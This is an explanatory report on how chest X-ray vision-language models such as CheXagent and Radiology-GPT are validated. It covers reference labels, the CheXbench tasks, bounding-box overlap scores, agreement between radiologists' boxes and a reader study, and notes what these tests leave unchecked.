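# How vision-language models for chest X-rays are validated, and what bounding-box overlap and gaze agreement leave untested

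## What a chest X-ray model does and what validation has to show

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Chest X-ray models of this kind answer questions about a radiograph, draft the radiologist's report, give the coordinates of a box around an abnormality, or write out reasoning before an answer. Validation means gathering evidence that doctors can rely on that output. The workload at stake is large, with more than 1.4 billion chest X-rays taken worldwide each year, according to *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024).

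Two common checks compare the model with a radiologist. One measures how much the model's box overlaps one a radiologist drew. The other uses eye tracking to compare the model's heat map with where radiologists looked. A model can do well on either check and still have reached its answer some other way, such as from the wording of the question. Understanding how that can happen takes some background on how a radiologist reads the image, how a model turns it into words, and where the "right answers" in the test sets come from.

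### Reading the image

On a chest X-ray, air appears black because it lets the beam through, bone and metal appear white because they absorb it, and fluid appears as a shade of grey in between. The WFSA's *Technical Aspects, a Standard Interpretation*, a tutorial for intensive-care doctors, explains that by convention the patient's left side appears on the right of the picture, as if the viewer were facing the patient.

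In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, usually taken when the patient cannot get out of bed, the beam enters through the front. Both are frontal views; a lateral view is taken from the side. The heart looks bigger on an AP film, so the limit for a normal heart is higher. *Chest Radiograph* (Krantz, 2023), a teaching chapter for emergency medicine, gives a normal heart width as under 50% of the chest's width on a PA film and under 55% on an AP film. To keep readers from stopping at the first thing they notice, the chapter also teaches a checklist that runs from A to H: airway, bones, cardiac, diaphragm, effusion, lung fields and foreign bodies, gastric bubble, and hila (the roots of the lungs).

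Radiologists call any abnormality or device worth reporting a "finding". Common findings include pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or cells), atelectasis (partial collapse), an enlarged heart, and tubes or pacemakers. A pleural effusion is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall. In an upright patient, the fluid sinks and fills the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and radiologists describe the angle as blunted. *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, which used CT scans as its reference, describes other signs, including the curved upper edge of the fluid and a shift of the structures in the middle of the chest.

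Sometimes the fluid is there but the signs are missing. According to Krantz, a PA film can hide 300 to 500 cubic centimetres of fluid that a lateral film would show. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* describes how, in a patient lying flat, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and leaves only a faint veil, with the normal vessel markings still visible through it. So even the best possible reading of one frontal image can be wrong about the patient.

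The radiologist records all this in a report. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, the Findings section describes what the image shows in anatomical and radiological terms, and the Impression gives the conclusion, with a specific diagnosis where possible. The radiologist also compares the image with earlier studies when they are available and should answer any specific clinical question in the request.

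In an invented example, a patient has a left pleural effusion. The frontal image is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, with x measured from the left edge and y from the top. A radiologist has drawn a bounding box around the effusion, from x 600 to 800 and from y 600 to 900. The box is low in the image, and it is on the right because a frontal X-ray shows the patient's left side on the right. It covers 60,000 of the million pixels, or 6%. The user asks the model, "Is there a pleural effusion?"

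### From pixels to words

CheXagent, built by Chen and colleagues, is a typical design with 3.1 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The first of its three parts, an image encoder, cuts the radiograph into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. In the invented case, squares 20 pixels wide would give 2,500 patches, with 150 inside the radiologist's box. The encoder is a transformer, a network that also uses information from the other patches to compute each patch's numbers, so the numbers for a patch inside the box may partly reflect something at the other end of the chest.

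Next, a small network called a projector converts each patch's list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 2,560, the length that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the patches and the words of the question together and computes a probability for every possible next word. For the invented case, "Yes" and "No" should have the highest probabilities. The model outputs one word, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation until the response is complete.

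Chen and colleagues first trained the language model on text alone, about 2.7 billion word fragments from clinical notes, scientific articles, Wikipedia-style pages and general sources. They trained the image encoder separately on about 1.05 million images with their reports or captions, then the projector, and finally the system on 8.5 million examples, each with an instruction and a desired response and nearly always an image. The language model therefore learned which medical words tend to go together before it received any images. This knowledge is useful, but it also lets the model answer some questions without an image.

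All the outputs come from the same word-by-word process. For a report, the instruction is to write the Findings section. To produce an Impression, CheXagent summarises the Findings text without receiving the image. Boxes are also written as text. One training example pairs the instruction to detect consolidation with the response "(17,40),(37,54)", which gives two opposite corners of a rectangle. Other systems compute the coordinates in a separate output layer, and *MAIRA-2* (2024) notes this difference when comparing its own text-generated boxes with earlier models. Both kinds of system do phrase grounding, which means drawing a box around whatever a phrase describes, such as "left retrocardiac opacity" (whitening behind the left side of the heart).

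A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. A trace that comes before the answer can influence it, because each word becomes input for the next. But next-word training only teaches the model to write likely text, and does not require the trace to describe the calculation that produced the answer.

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels said to matter for a model's output, usually shown as a coloured overlay on the X-ray. Software computes it from the model's internal quantities or from how the output shifts when parts of the image change. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) argue that such maps describe where a model attends, and that changing the image while keeping the question fixed tests more directly whether the answer depends on the image.

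### Where the right answers come from

Scoring a model requires a reference standard, meaning the labels, boxes or readings that count as correct. Three public datasets supply most of the reference standards relevant to this report. MIMIC-CXR (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*) holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients from one Boston hospital, with the reports that radiologists wrote in routine care. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, released 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations. MS-CXR, from *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision--Language Processing* (2022), pairs 1,153 report phrases with boxes on MIMIC-CXR images. It covers eight findings, and two board-certified radiologists verified it. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*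 (2025) still calls it a commonly used benchmark.

Most of the yes-or-no labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert come from software that extracts them from the radiologist's report, without anyone looking at the image again. The rule-based CheXpert program searches the Impression for mentions of each finding, including synonyms and abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain). The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. If the radiologist did not mention the finding, the label stays blank.

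In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), Johnson, Pollard and colleagues ran this program and a second one, NegBio, on the MIMIC-CXR reports. They used the Impression section where there was one (83.2% of reports), otherwise the Findings, and otherwise the last section. One sample report includes the sentence "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion," but its effusion label is simply positive. A model that answers "No" would be marked wrong against that label, although the radiologist was not sure there was any fluid.

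In the MIMIC-CXR training set, the label for pleural effusion is blank in about six in ten studies. When a radiologist leaves out a finding, the most likely reason is that it is absent, but there are many others. Irvin and colleagues' table of training labels has columns only for positive, uncertain and negative, and every row adds up to the same total, so the unmentioned cases must be counted as negative.

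To check the labels, a radiologist labelled the text of 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand. This check measures how well the software reads reports, not whether the image shows the finding. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) studies the mismatch between report labels and image labels. Some mismatch is expected, because radiologists in routine care also see a short clinical summary, the reason for the examination and earlier images, any of which can shape a report. Pneumonia is strictly a clinical diagnosis, but Irvin and colleagues kept it as a label for images that suggest infection. For a stronger standard, they had three radiologists label 200 validation studies from the images, and used the consensus of five other radiologists for 500 test studies.

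### Five claims

A validation study may support any of five claims about a system. Each claim is about the system's behaviour over many cases, and the single invented case only shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false.

1. The answer is correct, meaning that it matches the reference standard.
2. The finding is in the right place. The usual score is intersection over union, the area that the model's box and the radiologist's box share divided by the area they cover together.
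3. The answer depends on the evidence there: it would change if someone removed or altered that evidence in the image.
4. The stated reasoning is true, and it is what produced the answer.
5. Readers and patients do better with the system than without it.

Suppose the model correctly answers "Yes" to the question about the effusion. Asked for the location, it gives (200,600),(400,900), which is the base of the right lung, where there is no fluid. This box does not overlap the correct one at all, yet the model's score on the yes-or-no question stays perfect. A model that answers "Yes" to every question about effusions would also be right on this case. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that accuracy on labels derived from reports cannot distinguish a model that uses the image from one that infers the answer from the name of the finding, or from which findings tend to occur together in its training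 text.

Suppose the box is exactly right, (600,600),(800,900), but the model still answers "Yes" to the same question when that region is covered. The box and the answer may come from two separate requests, and the calculations behind them need not agree. If the model was asked to locate the *left* pleural effusion, the request already gave the side, and effusions in upright patients collect at the base of the lung, so a model can place a fair box from the typical location alone. The "Yes" could have come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being evidence of the disease. *Making the Most of Text Semantics* gives the example of chest tubes, which are correlated with mentions of pneumothorax in reports because doctors insert them to treat it. A model that relies on the tube will therefore do well on patients already diagnosed and badly on untreated patients, who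 need the diagnosis most.

A model's answer can depend on the right region even when its explanation is wrong about why. Suppose covering the box changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", and covering an equal area elsewhere does not. The model's trace includes the sentence "The left costophrenic angle is blunted, so there is an effusion." The angle is blunted, but the answer may depend only on the whiteness of the lower lung, which pneumonia, masses, oedema and collapsed lung can also cause. In that case, the model would also answer "Yes" for a left-sided pneumonia with a sharp angle, and might generate the same sentence. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the answer depended on, so the stated reason for the first patient's answer would be true but unfaithful. A radiologist can check whether each sentence of a trace is true by comparing it with the film, but testing faithfulness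 requires altering the cited feature, here the angle, while keeping the rest of the region unchanged.

A model's answer may be correct, accurately located and faithfully explained, and still not help anyone. A radiologist is unlikely to miss an effusion that spans a fifth of the image's width, and reading the model's paragraph about it takes time. The radiologist might also go straight to the flagged fluid, leave the checklist unfinished and miss a badly placed tube. The treating doctor may already know about the effusion and leave the treatment unchanged. Evidence of whether the model helps comes from reader studies, in which radiologists read cases with or without it under controlled conditions, as eight radiologists did for Chen and colleagues. Measuring effects on patients also requires follow-up in the clinic.

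The claims do not have to hold in this order. A drafted report can save a resident time even if much of it came from stock phrases, because typing is slow and most sentences in a routine report are predictable. A time saving is therefore not evidence that the draft came from the image. A wrong answer can also depend on the right region, as when a model mistakes the fluid in the box for pneumonia and answers "No". So if the answer changes when someone covers the box, that is not evidence that the original answer was right.

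## How CheXagent and Radiology-GPT were tested

Two models share the name CheXagent. Chen and colleagues released the first, with 8 billion parameters, in January 2024 and the second, with 3.1 billion, in December 2024. The December model had the fuller evaluation, which consisted of a benchmark called CheXbench and a reader study. Radiology-GPT, from 2023, works on the text of reports, not on images.

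### The eight tasks of CheXbench

| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| View classification | 600 | Say whether the image is AP, PA or lateral | Accuracy, three options |
| Temporal classification | 62 | Compare two images of one patient: improved, stable or worsened | Accuracy, three options |
| Disease identification | 2,684 | Say whether a finding is present (433 items), pick the one that is present (864), or pick the right set of findings (1,387) | Accuracy, two or four options |
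| Fine-grained reasoning | 380 | Choose between two phrases that differ by one word | Accuracy, two options |
| Visual question answering | 238 | Answer yes-or-no questions from two older test sets, SLAKE and Rad-Restruct | Accuracy, two options |
| Phrase grounding | 149 | Draw a box around what a phrase describes | Box overlap |
| Findings generation | 2,451 | Write the Findings section | Text scores |
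| Findings summarisation | 1,394 | Turn the Findings into an Impression, without the image | Text score |

Five of the eight tasks are multiple choice. The model receives one or two images, a question and a few options, and Chen and colleagues checked whether its response contained the correct option. This makes scoring simple, but it also shows the model the right answer among the options, which a radiologist reading a new film never has. Random guessing scores a third on view classification and half on any two-option task.

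Accuracy on disease identification ranged from 0.569 to 0.903 across subtasks and datasets. An accuracy of 0.57 would be poor on a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets 0.5, but respectable with four options, where guessing gets 0.25. The reference standards also differ. Expert radiologists labelled the CheXpert test images, while the labels for OpenI, a collection from Indiana University, come from medical index terms. Chen and colleagues kept OpenI out of training to test the model on an unfamiliar collection, and its disease-identification results there followed much the same pattern as on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

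This benchmark uses "reasoning" in a narrow sense. In each fine-grained reasoning item, the model picks between two options, such as "left-sided pleural effusion" and "right-sided pleural effusion", and nobody scored a written explanation. Of the 380 items, 293 test which side the finding is on, 58 test its severity, and 29 test whether it is in the upper or lower region.

### Accuracy without looking

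A model can score well by always giving the same answer if that answer is usually right. Balanced accuracy partly corrects for this by averaging sensitivity (the share of patients with the finding for whom the model answers "Yes") and specificity (the share of patients without it for whom the model answers "No"). The table shows four invented cases, each with 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Test set | How the model answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
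|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present in all 100 | Always "Yes" | 100 of 100 | No such patients | 100% | Cannot be computed |
| Finding present in 80 | Always "Yes" | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Finding present in 80 | Reads the image, with some errors | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Effusion present in 45 of 50 questions, pneumothorax in 5 of 50 | "Yes" to every effusion question, "No" to every pneumothorax question | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 90% |

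In the first case, the model gets a perfect score without an image. Every patient in the test set has the finding, so the test cannot distinguish this model from a perfect one. In the second and third cases, the two models have the same accuracy but different balanced accuracy.

The last case shows why the fix is only partial. This model ignores the image and answers from the name of the finding alone, yet its balanced accuracy over the whole test is 90%. That accuracy falls to 50% for both effusion and pneumothorax when it is calculated separately for each finding. Even the per-finding figure can overstate how well a model reads images if the question contains other clues, such as mention of a chest tube. A text-only control, in which a model answers the same questions without the image, tests for this directly.

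Chen and colleagues balanced the classes in CheXbench "to the extent possible", and the January 2024 results suggest that this helped reveal models that always give the same answer. Such a model scores exactly 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. Four of the six competing models scored exactly 50.0% on the pneumonia questions, and a constant answer is the most likely explanation. CheXagent scored 81.0%.

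The fine-grained items about region are less balanced, with 19 on the lower part of the chest and 10 on the upper. If those counts refer to the correct option, a model that always chose "lower" would get 66%. The SLAKE questions also look easy. InstructBLIP, a general-purpose model, scored 60% or less on every yes-or-no disease test in January 2024 but 86.4% on SLAKE, ahead of CheXagent's 78.1%. A good score on SLAKE is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise disease.

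### Phrase grounding on 149 items

CheXagent's boxes reached a mean IoU of 0.627 on phrases from MS-CXR. The next-best mean IoU in the comparison was 0.535, from a version of TransVG, a model built only for grounding. CheXagent's mean average precision, which counts boxes as hits or misses at set levels of overlap, was 0.810.

The test is small, with 149 items, or about 19 for each of the eight findings in MS-CXR. The comparison with rival systems may also be unfair. Chen and colleagues' scores for three of the rivals match, to the second decimal, those in *ChEX* (2024), the paper on one of them. Chen and colleagues probably took the scores from there instead of running the older models on their own test items. That is fair only if both groups tested on the same items, and research groups have divided MS-CXR in different ways. The *MAIRA-2* team found that its test set shared only 30 phrases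 with the one used for ChEX, and compared the two models on those.

It is harder to tell whether CheXagent was trained on the test images. MS-CXR is one of the 32 datasets in its training collection. Chen and colleagues write that they strictly followed the "official or traditional" division of each dataset into training and test parts, which should have kept the 149 phrase-and-box pairs out of the grounding examples. But the images come from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied training examples for other tasks, including report writing. Unless all 149 items belong to the test part of MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent could have been trained on some of these images together with their full reports, which contain the phrases it later has to locate.

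*M4CXR* (2024), another multi-task chest X-ray model, prevented this leakage by excluding every MS-CXR image from its training data for all tasks before testing on 167 images. Chen and colleagues describe no such step, so leakage is possible, though nobody has shown that it happened.

### Scores for report text

Checking 2,451 generated Findings sections by hand is impractical, so Chen and colleagues automatically compared each one with the radiologist's report. They used three scores, which in practice run from 0 to 1.

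**CheXbert F1** uses CheXbert, which labels a report for the same 14 conditions as the CheXpert program. F1 combines the share of conditions in the draft that are also in the radiologist's report with the share of conditions in the radiologist's report that are also in the draft. CheXagent scored 0.444 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.403 on CheXpert.

**RadGraph F1** similarly compares smaller units. Another program extracts clinical terms and the relations between them, such as an opacity and its location, and the score measures how many the two texts share. CheXagent scored 0.266 and 0.288.

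**BERTScore** turns both texts into lists of numbers with a language model and measures how similar the lists are. CheXagent scored 0.488 and 0.491.

One draft from the reader study shows what each score can miss. For a patient with a fever of unclear source, CheXagent's draft described slightly increased markings in both lungs and ruled out a pleural effusion. The radiologist kept most of the text but added a small left effusion, commenting that it was easiest to see on the lateral view.

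The two versions share most of their words, so BERTScore would stay high even though the draft missed an important finding, the effusion. CheXbert F1 would fall because the effusion label changes from absent to present. But if the draft had described a large *right* effusion, the label would have been correct, since CheXbert records neither side nor size. RadGraph F1 can detect a wrong side, but it counts all shared terms equally, so missing an effusion lowers the score about as much as missing a remark about the spine.

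The radiologist also changed "stable" to "normal" in the sentence about the heart. "Stable" implies a comparison with an earlier film. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, call such content uninferable because a model cannot get it from the image. It includes references to previous studies, past treatment and conversations with other doctors. Real reports contain a lot of this content, so a model can raise its text-overlap score by imitating it.

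Jiang and colleagues also show that reports can score well on text similarity but poorly on medical content. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote reports for the Indiana University images that scored 0.311 on METEOR, a word-matching measure that accepts synonyms, compared with the best published score of 0.208. The same reports had a CheXbert F1 of only 0.059 for conditions that were present. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label images directly, it produced about the same distribution of labels whichever condition the patient had.

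All of these scores use a single radiologist's report as the ground truth, so a draft that includes a real finding the radiologist left out scores lower. The scoring programs also compare only text, so a draft built from stock phrases can score as well as one based on the X-ray.

### Where CheXagent ranks in 2025 and 2026

*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public leaderboard for generated reports, with eight scores and four datasets. The largest is a private collection of 10,000 studies from 67 US medical sites. A competition on the leaderboard ran until March 2025 and compared 24 models. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

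On the private collection, CheXagent's place depends heavily on the score:

- By FineRadScore it came 15th. Here a language model lists the corrections that would turn the draft into the radiologist's report, grades each from 1 to 4 for severity, and the worst one counts.
- By RadCliQ, which combines CheXbert labels, RadGraph F1, BERTScore and a count of matching words, it came 22nd.
- By GREEN, which also uses a language model to find clinically significant errors, it came 23rd.

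CheXagent's 15th place is less informative than it looks because the FineRadScore results are close together. Converted back to the severity scale, the average is about 2.1 for the best model and 2.2 for CheXagent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scores agree poorly with one another. The leading systems also had trouble with abnormal images. The best of them, MedVersa, wrote reports without a significant error for 43% of abnormal studies, while MAIRA-2 did so for 92% of normal ones. A test set with many normal images will therefore make every model look better.

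This ranking and several later comparisons use the 8-billion-parameter CheXagent. *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that CheXagent scored 57.1% on Rad-Restruct, 78.1% on SLAKE and 59.0% on fine-grained reasoning, the same figures as in January 2024. *RadAgents* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating models from Oracle and Lehigh University, also reports these figures.

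ChestAgentBench is a harder test, with 2,500 six-option questions, so guessing would get about 17%. CheXagent scored 39.5%, GPT-4o 56.4%, X-Ragent 71.7% and RadAgents 73.6%. X-Ragent and RadAgents are agents, in which a language model calls other programs to segment organs, measure the heart or enlarge a region before it answers. CheXagent is one of the programs that RadAgents can call. On fine-grained reasoning, CheXagent scored higher than GPT-4o, 59.0% to 51.1%, but neither was far above the 50% that guessing would get.

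CheXagent has fallen well behind on most of these tests, but its ranking is weak evidence about the December 2024 model, the one with the published grounding result and the reader study. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *CheXpercept* that most evaluations test only whether a model can tell if a disease is present. Their benchmark also tests whether a model can judge if an outline of the abnormality is right, correct it and identify the abnormality's features. The 14 models they tested did adequately only on the coarse task of detecting disease.

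### The reader study

Chen and colleagues modelled their reader study on an academic hospital, where a resident (a radiologist in training) drafts the report and an attending (a senior radiologist) corrects it. Four residents and four attendings took part. The researchers drew 50 cases at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and gave each reader 30. Each resident wrote 10 reports from scratch and edited 20 CheXagent drafts. Each attending edited 10 drafts by residents and 20 straight from CheXagent. Readers saw the cases in random order and did not know who or what had written a draft. The software timed the editing and left out the time spent on feedback questions.

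Residents took an average of 99.9 seconds to edit a CheXagent draft, 36% less than the 156.4 seconds they took to write a report (p < 0.0001). Attendings took 79.7 seconds with a CheXagent draft and 83.0 with a resident's. This difference was not significant, but that does not establish that the two kinds of draft are equally quick to correct. With 80 and 40 readings and the spread that Chen and colleagues report, a rough calculation allows for anything from about 20 seconds faster to 13 seconds slower with CheXagent.

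Residents changed 52.5% of the drafts because of content, such as a missing finding, a false one or a wrong severity, and 32.5% because of style. Attendings changed 51.3% for content and 27.5% for style.

Readers also rated how well a draft addressed the reason for the examination, on a scale from −10 to 10. Residents gave CheXagent's drafts 5.25. Attendings gave them 4.56 and the residents' drafts 5.63, again without a significant difference. Residents reported that the draft sped up their writing in 81.2% of cases, and that in about half of those it also helped them interpret the image. Attendings reported help with interpretation in 7.5% of cases, whether CheXagent or a resident had written the draft.

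Most of the time saved is typing time. The readers typed their reports, and Chen and colleagues name a comparison with dictation as future work. The radiologist who reported on the patient with the fever, for example, spent 91.1 seconds on the report, less than their usual 117.6 seconds, but still answered that the draft, which had missed the effusion, had not improved efficiency.

More seriously, nobody compared the finished reports with an independent reference standard. Chen and colleagues conclude that the drafts save time "while maintaining quality", but their evidence for quality is the rating and the edits. If a reader accepted a draft with a missed finding, the report would count as quick and satisfactory. A useful follow-up would have several radiologists agree on the findings in each case and then count the errors in reports written with and without a draft.

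### Radiology-GPT takes no image

In *Radiology-GPT*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, a general language model, on 122,014 MIMIC-CXR reports. In each example, the input was the Findings section with an instruction to derive the impression, and the target was the radiologist's Impression. They did not use the MIMIC-CXR images.

Liu and colleagues had two radiologists independently rate the output for ten reports, drawn at random from the MIMIC-CXR and OpenI test sets. The radiologists scored it from 1 to 5 for understandability, coherence, relevance, conciseness and clinical utility. Liu and colleagues did not use scores that count matching words because, they argued, radiologists differ in style and may interpret the same findings differently.

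Radiology-GPT scored about the same as ChatGPT on understandability, slightly higher on coherence, and higher on conciseness and clinical utility. It scored slightly lower on relevance, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its shorter answers. Three general models, StableLM, Dolly and LLaMA, did worse on every measure. Ten reports and two raters are enough to show that a model writes sensible radiology prose, but too few to rank it against a model of similar quality.

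The ratings measure how well the Impression follows from the Findings, not whether either fits the patient. If the Findings for the invented patient with the left effusion wrongly described clear lungs, Radiology-GPT would produce an Impression of a normal chest, and a radiologist who saw only the two texts could give it full marks for coherence. Bounding boxes and saliency maps on the X-ray don't apply to this model because it never receives the X-ray. Liu and colleagues list combining it with image-reading models as a possible future step.

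### The claim in the IMACT-CXR paper

In *IMACT-CXR*, a paper on a tutoring program for people learning to read chest X-rays, Le, Vu and colleagues (2025) write that CheXagent and Radiology-GPT "demonstrate image-grounded reasoning" but lack, among other things, "focus validation via bounding-box overlap, and eye gaze validation".

The first half of Le and colleagues' claim is wrong for Radiology-GPT, and the second half is true only in the sense that the model takes no images and so has no visual focus to validate. For CheXagent, they cite the December 2024 paper, which reports the mean IoU of 0.627 on MS-CXR. They are right that Chen and colleagues did not compare CheXagent with eye-tracking data.

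The word "focus" may cause part of the confusion. In IMACT-CXR, the *student* draws the box. The program computes its IoU with the reference box and lets the student continue only if the overlap reaches 0.6. The gaze measures also track the student, recording which lobes of the lungs the student looked at, for how long and in what order. The sentence is fair as a remark about teaching features, since neither CheXagent nor Radiology-GPT checks a learner's boxes or eye movements, but it is not evidence about whether anyone has validated the models.

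IMACT-CXR includes a vision-language model, NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which writes out reasoning when a student asks for it or keeps struggling. Le and colleagues do not test what that model bases its answers on. A student could pass the box check and then read an explanation from a model that had relied on something else.

Le and colleagues tested three tutors with one student, who worked through 20 cases. One tutor was Radiology-GPT, a text model that they describe as image-grounded without explaining how it received the images. The student's mean IoU was 0.59 with IMACT-CXR and 0.51 with Radiology-GPT. Le and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for a study with more participants. They also report that 63% of cases passed the overlap check with IMACT-CXR, which is hard to follow because it would be 12.6 cases out of 20.

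### Which of the five claims the tests address

| Claim | CheXagent | Radiology-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer is correct | Tested on thousands of questions and reports | Tested only for agreement with the Findings text, on ten reports |
| 2. The finding is in the right place | Tested on 149 phrases | Does not apply |
| 3. The answer depends on the evidence there | Not tested | Does not apply |
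| 4. The stated reasoning is true and produced the answer | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5. Readers and patients do better | Tested for time and readers' opinions, not for accuracy or patients | Two radiologists' opinion of clinical utility |

CheXbench contains some indirect evidence on the third claim. The January 2024 version of CheXagent named the view correctly for 97.5% of MIMIC-CXR images. Guessing would get 33%, and the question contains no hint of the answer, so the model was certainly using the image. But when it answered "Yes" to a question about an effusion, it may have relied on something other than the fluid.

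## How bounding-box overlap is measured and where the score misleads

Chen and colleagues tested whether CheXagent locates findings correctly by scoring the overlap between its boxes and reference boxes. Such scores are ratios of areas. Let P be the box the model predicts and R the reference box.

- Intersection over union (IoU) = area shared by P and R ÷ total area covered by the two boxes
- Box precision = shared area ÷ area of P
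- Box recall = shared area ÷ area of R
- Dice = twice the shared area ÷ (area of P + area of R)

For the invented patient with the left effusion, R spans x = 600 to 800 and y = 600 to 900, an area of 60,000 pixels. The table lists the scores for five possible predictions.

| Predicted box | Shared area | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 20 pixels too far to one side | 54,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
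| Right size, 50 pixels too far to one side | 45,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300 by 700 pixels, containing all of R | 60,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 100 by 100 pixels, inside R | 10,000 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Right size, over the other lung | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low IoU can mean the box is too big, too small or off to one side. Together, precision and recall can distinguish these errors, but either one alone is easy to inflate. A box around the whole image has perfect recall, and a tiny box inside the effusion has perfect precision. IoU is also zero for both a box that just misses the effusion and one in the wrong lung.

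The same shift in position lowers the overlap score more for small findings than for large ones. A 20-pixel shift left the effusion box at 0.82, but it would bring a nodule with a 40-by-40-pixel reference box down to 0.33. A radiologist would look at the same spot either way. A model's average score can therefore fall simply because a test set contains more nodules.

Mean IoU is the average over all test items. A mean of 0.60 could come from 100 boxes that are each slightly off, or from 60 perfect boxes and 40 in the wrong lung. Many papers therefore also count hits, which are boxes whose IoU reaches a set threshold. Average precision (AP) at a threshold also takes the model's confidence into account. A program sorts the boxes from most to least confident and, at each hit, records the share of hits so far. AP is the sum of those shares divided by the number of reference boxes. With three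 phrases ranked hit, miss, hit, AP is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 3, or 0.56. If the miss had come last, AP would be 0.67.

Whether a box counts as a hit depends on the threshold. *Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts* (2026) uses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The 300-by-700 box, which covers most of a lung, is a hit at 0.1 and a miss at 0.3.

The pointing game, another score for heat maps, counts a hit if the map's highest value falls inside the reference region. The rest of the map doesn't affect the score, so a map with high values across the whole chest can still count as a hit.

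### Who drew the reference boxes

MS-CXR contains 1,153 phrase-and-box pairs on 1,047 images. According to *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, some of the regions came from two earlier collections, REFLACX and MIMIC-CXR-Annotations. The dataset's creators corrected boxes where necessary, added new studies and paired each region with a sentence from a real report. Radiologists had marked the REFLACX regions as ellipses. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (2021) describes how the researchers reviewed examples with low IoU between readers before the second phase.

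In VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of 18,000 X-rays, three radiologists independently drew boxes on each training image, and five radiologists reached a consensus on each test image. Software drew most of the boxes in Chest ImaGenome, and they outline anatomical regions, such as the lower zone of the left lung, instead of disease. A model can score well against such a box by finding the lung zone without locating the disease in it.

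Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *PadChest-GR*, describe their procedure in the most detail. Fourteen radiologists at a hospital in Alicante, nine senior and five junior, took part, and two of them independently boxed each finding. The researchers then chose one of the two sets as official by applying a list of rules in order:

1. Prefer the set that has any boxes at all.
2. Prefer a set with at least 80% of its area inside the other.
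3. Prefer a senior radiologist's set.
4. Prefer the set with more boxes.
5. Prefer the set with the smaller total area.

A random draw settled the remaining 436 cases, or 7%. The second rule favours tight boxes, so a model that draws larger ones will lose points on PadChest-GR even when it has located the finding correctly. The number and size of boxes also depend on the annotation instructions. The *MAIRA-2* team had two sets of X-rays annotated under slightly different guidelines, and one set had fewer, larger boxes, especially for findings on both sides of the chest.

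When a finding has several boxes, evaluators must also choose whether to score them together or separately. Suppose the invented patient also had fluid at the base of the right lung, with a second reference box of the same size from x 200 to 400. A model draws one wide box across both lungs and the spine, from x 200 to 800. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) merges all the boxes for a finding into one area before computing IoU, which would give this prediction 0.67. Scoring the wide box against each reference box separately would give 0.33. If the model had instead drawn only the left lung's box, and drawn it perfectly, its merged score would be 0.50, lower than the wide box's.

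### How closely radiologists' boxes agree

In PadChest-GR, 5,242 findings have two sets of boxes, the official set and one from a second radiologist. The median IoU between the two sets is 0.530, so a model that copied the second radiologist exactly would have the same median score against the official set.

*CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on pairs of X-rays taken at different times. A second radiologist redrew the boxes without seeing the originals. The mean IoU over 497 matched cases was 0.43 on both the earlier and later images. About 70% of the matched boxes reached 0.3, but only 39% reached 0.5. Agreement was highest for an enlarged heart, at about 0.70, and lowest for consolidation on the earlier images and pneumothorax on the later ones, at about 0.31. The instructions allowed a general box around a finely scattered abnormality and asked readers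 to keep the number of boxes low, which probably increased disagreement about where a box should end.

Some of the disagreement comes from a consistent difference in how large radiologists draw their outlines. CheXlocalize (Saporta et al., 2022) has outlines from two separate groups of radiologists who followed the same instructions. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared the two sets on 1,294 image-finding pairs. The typical outline from one group had 68% of the area of the other group's. At that ratio, the IoU could not exceed 0.68, even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger one.

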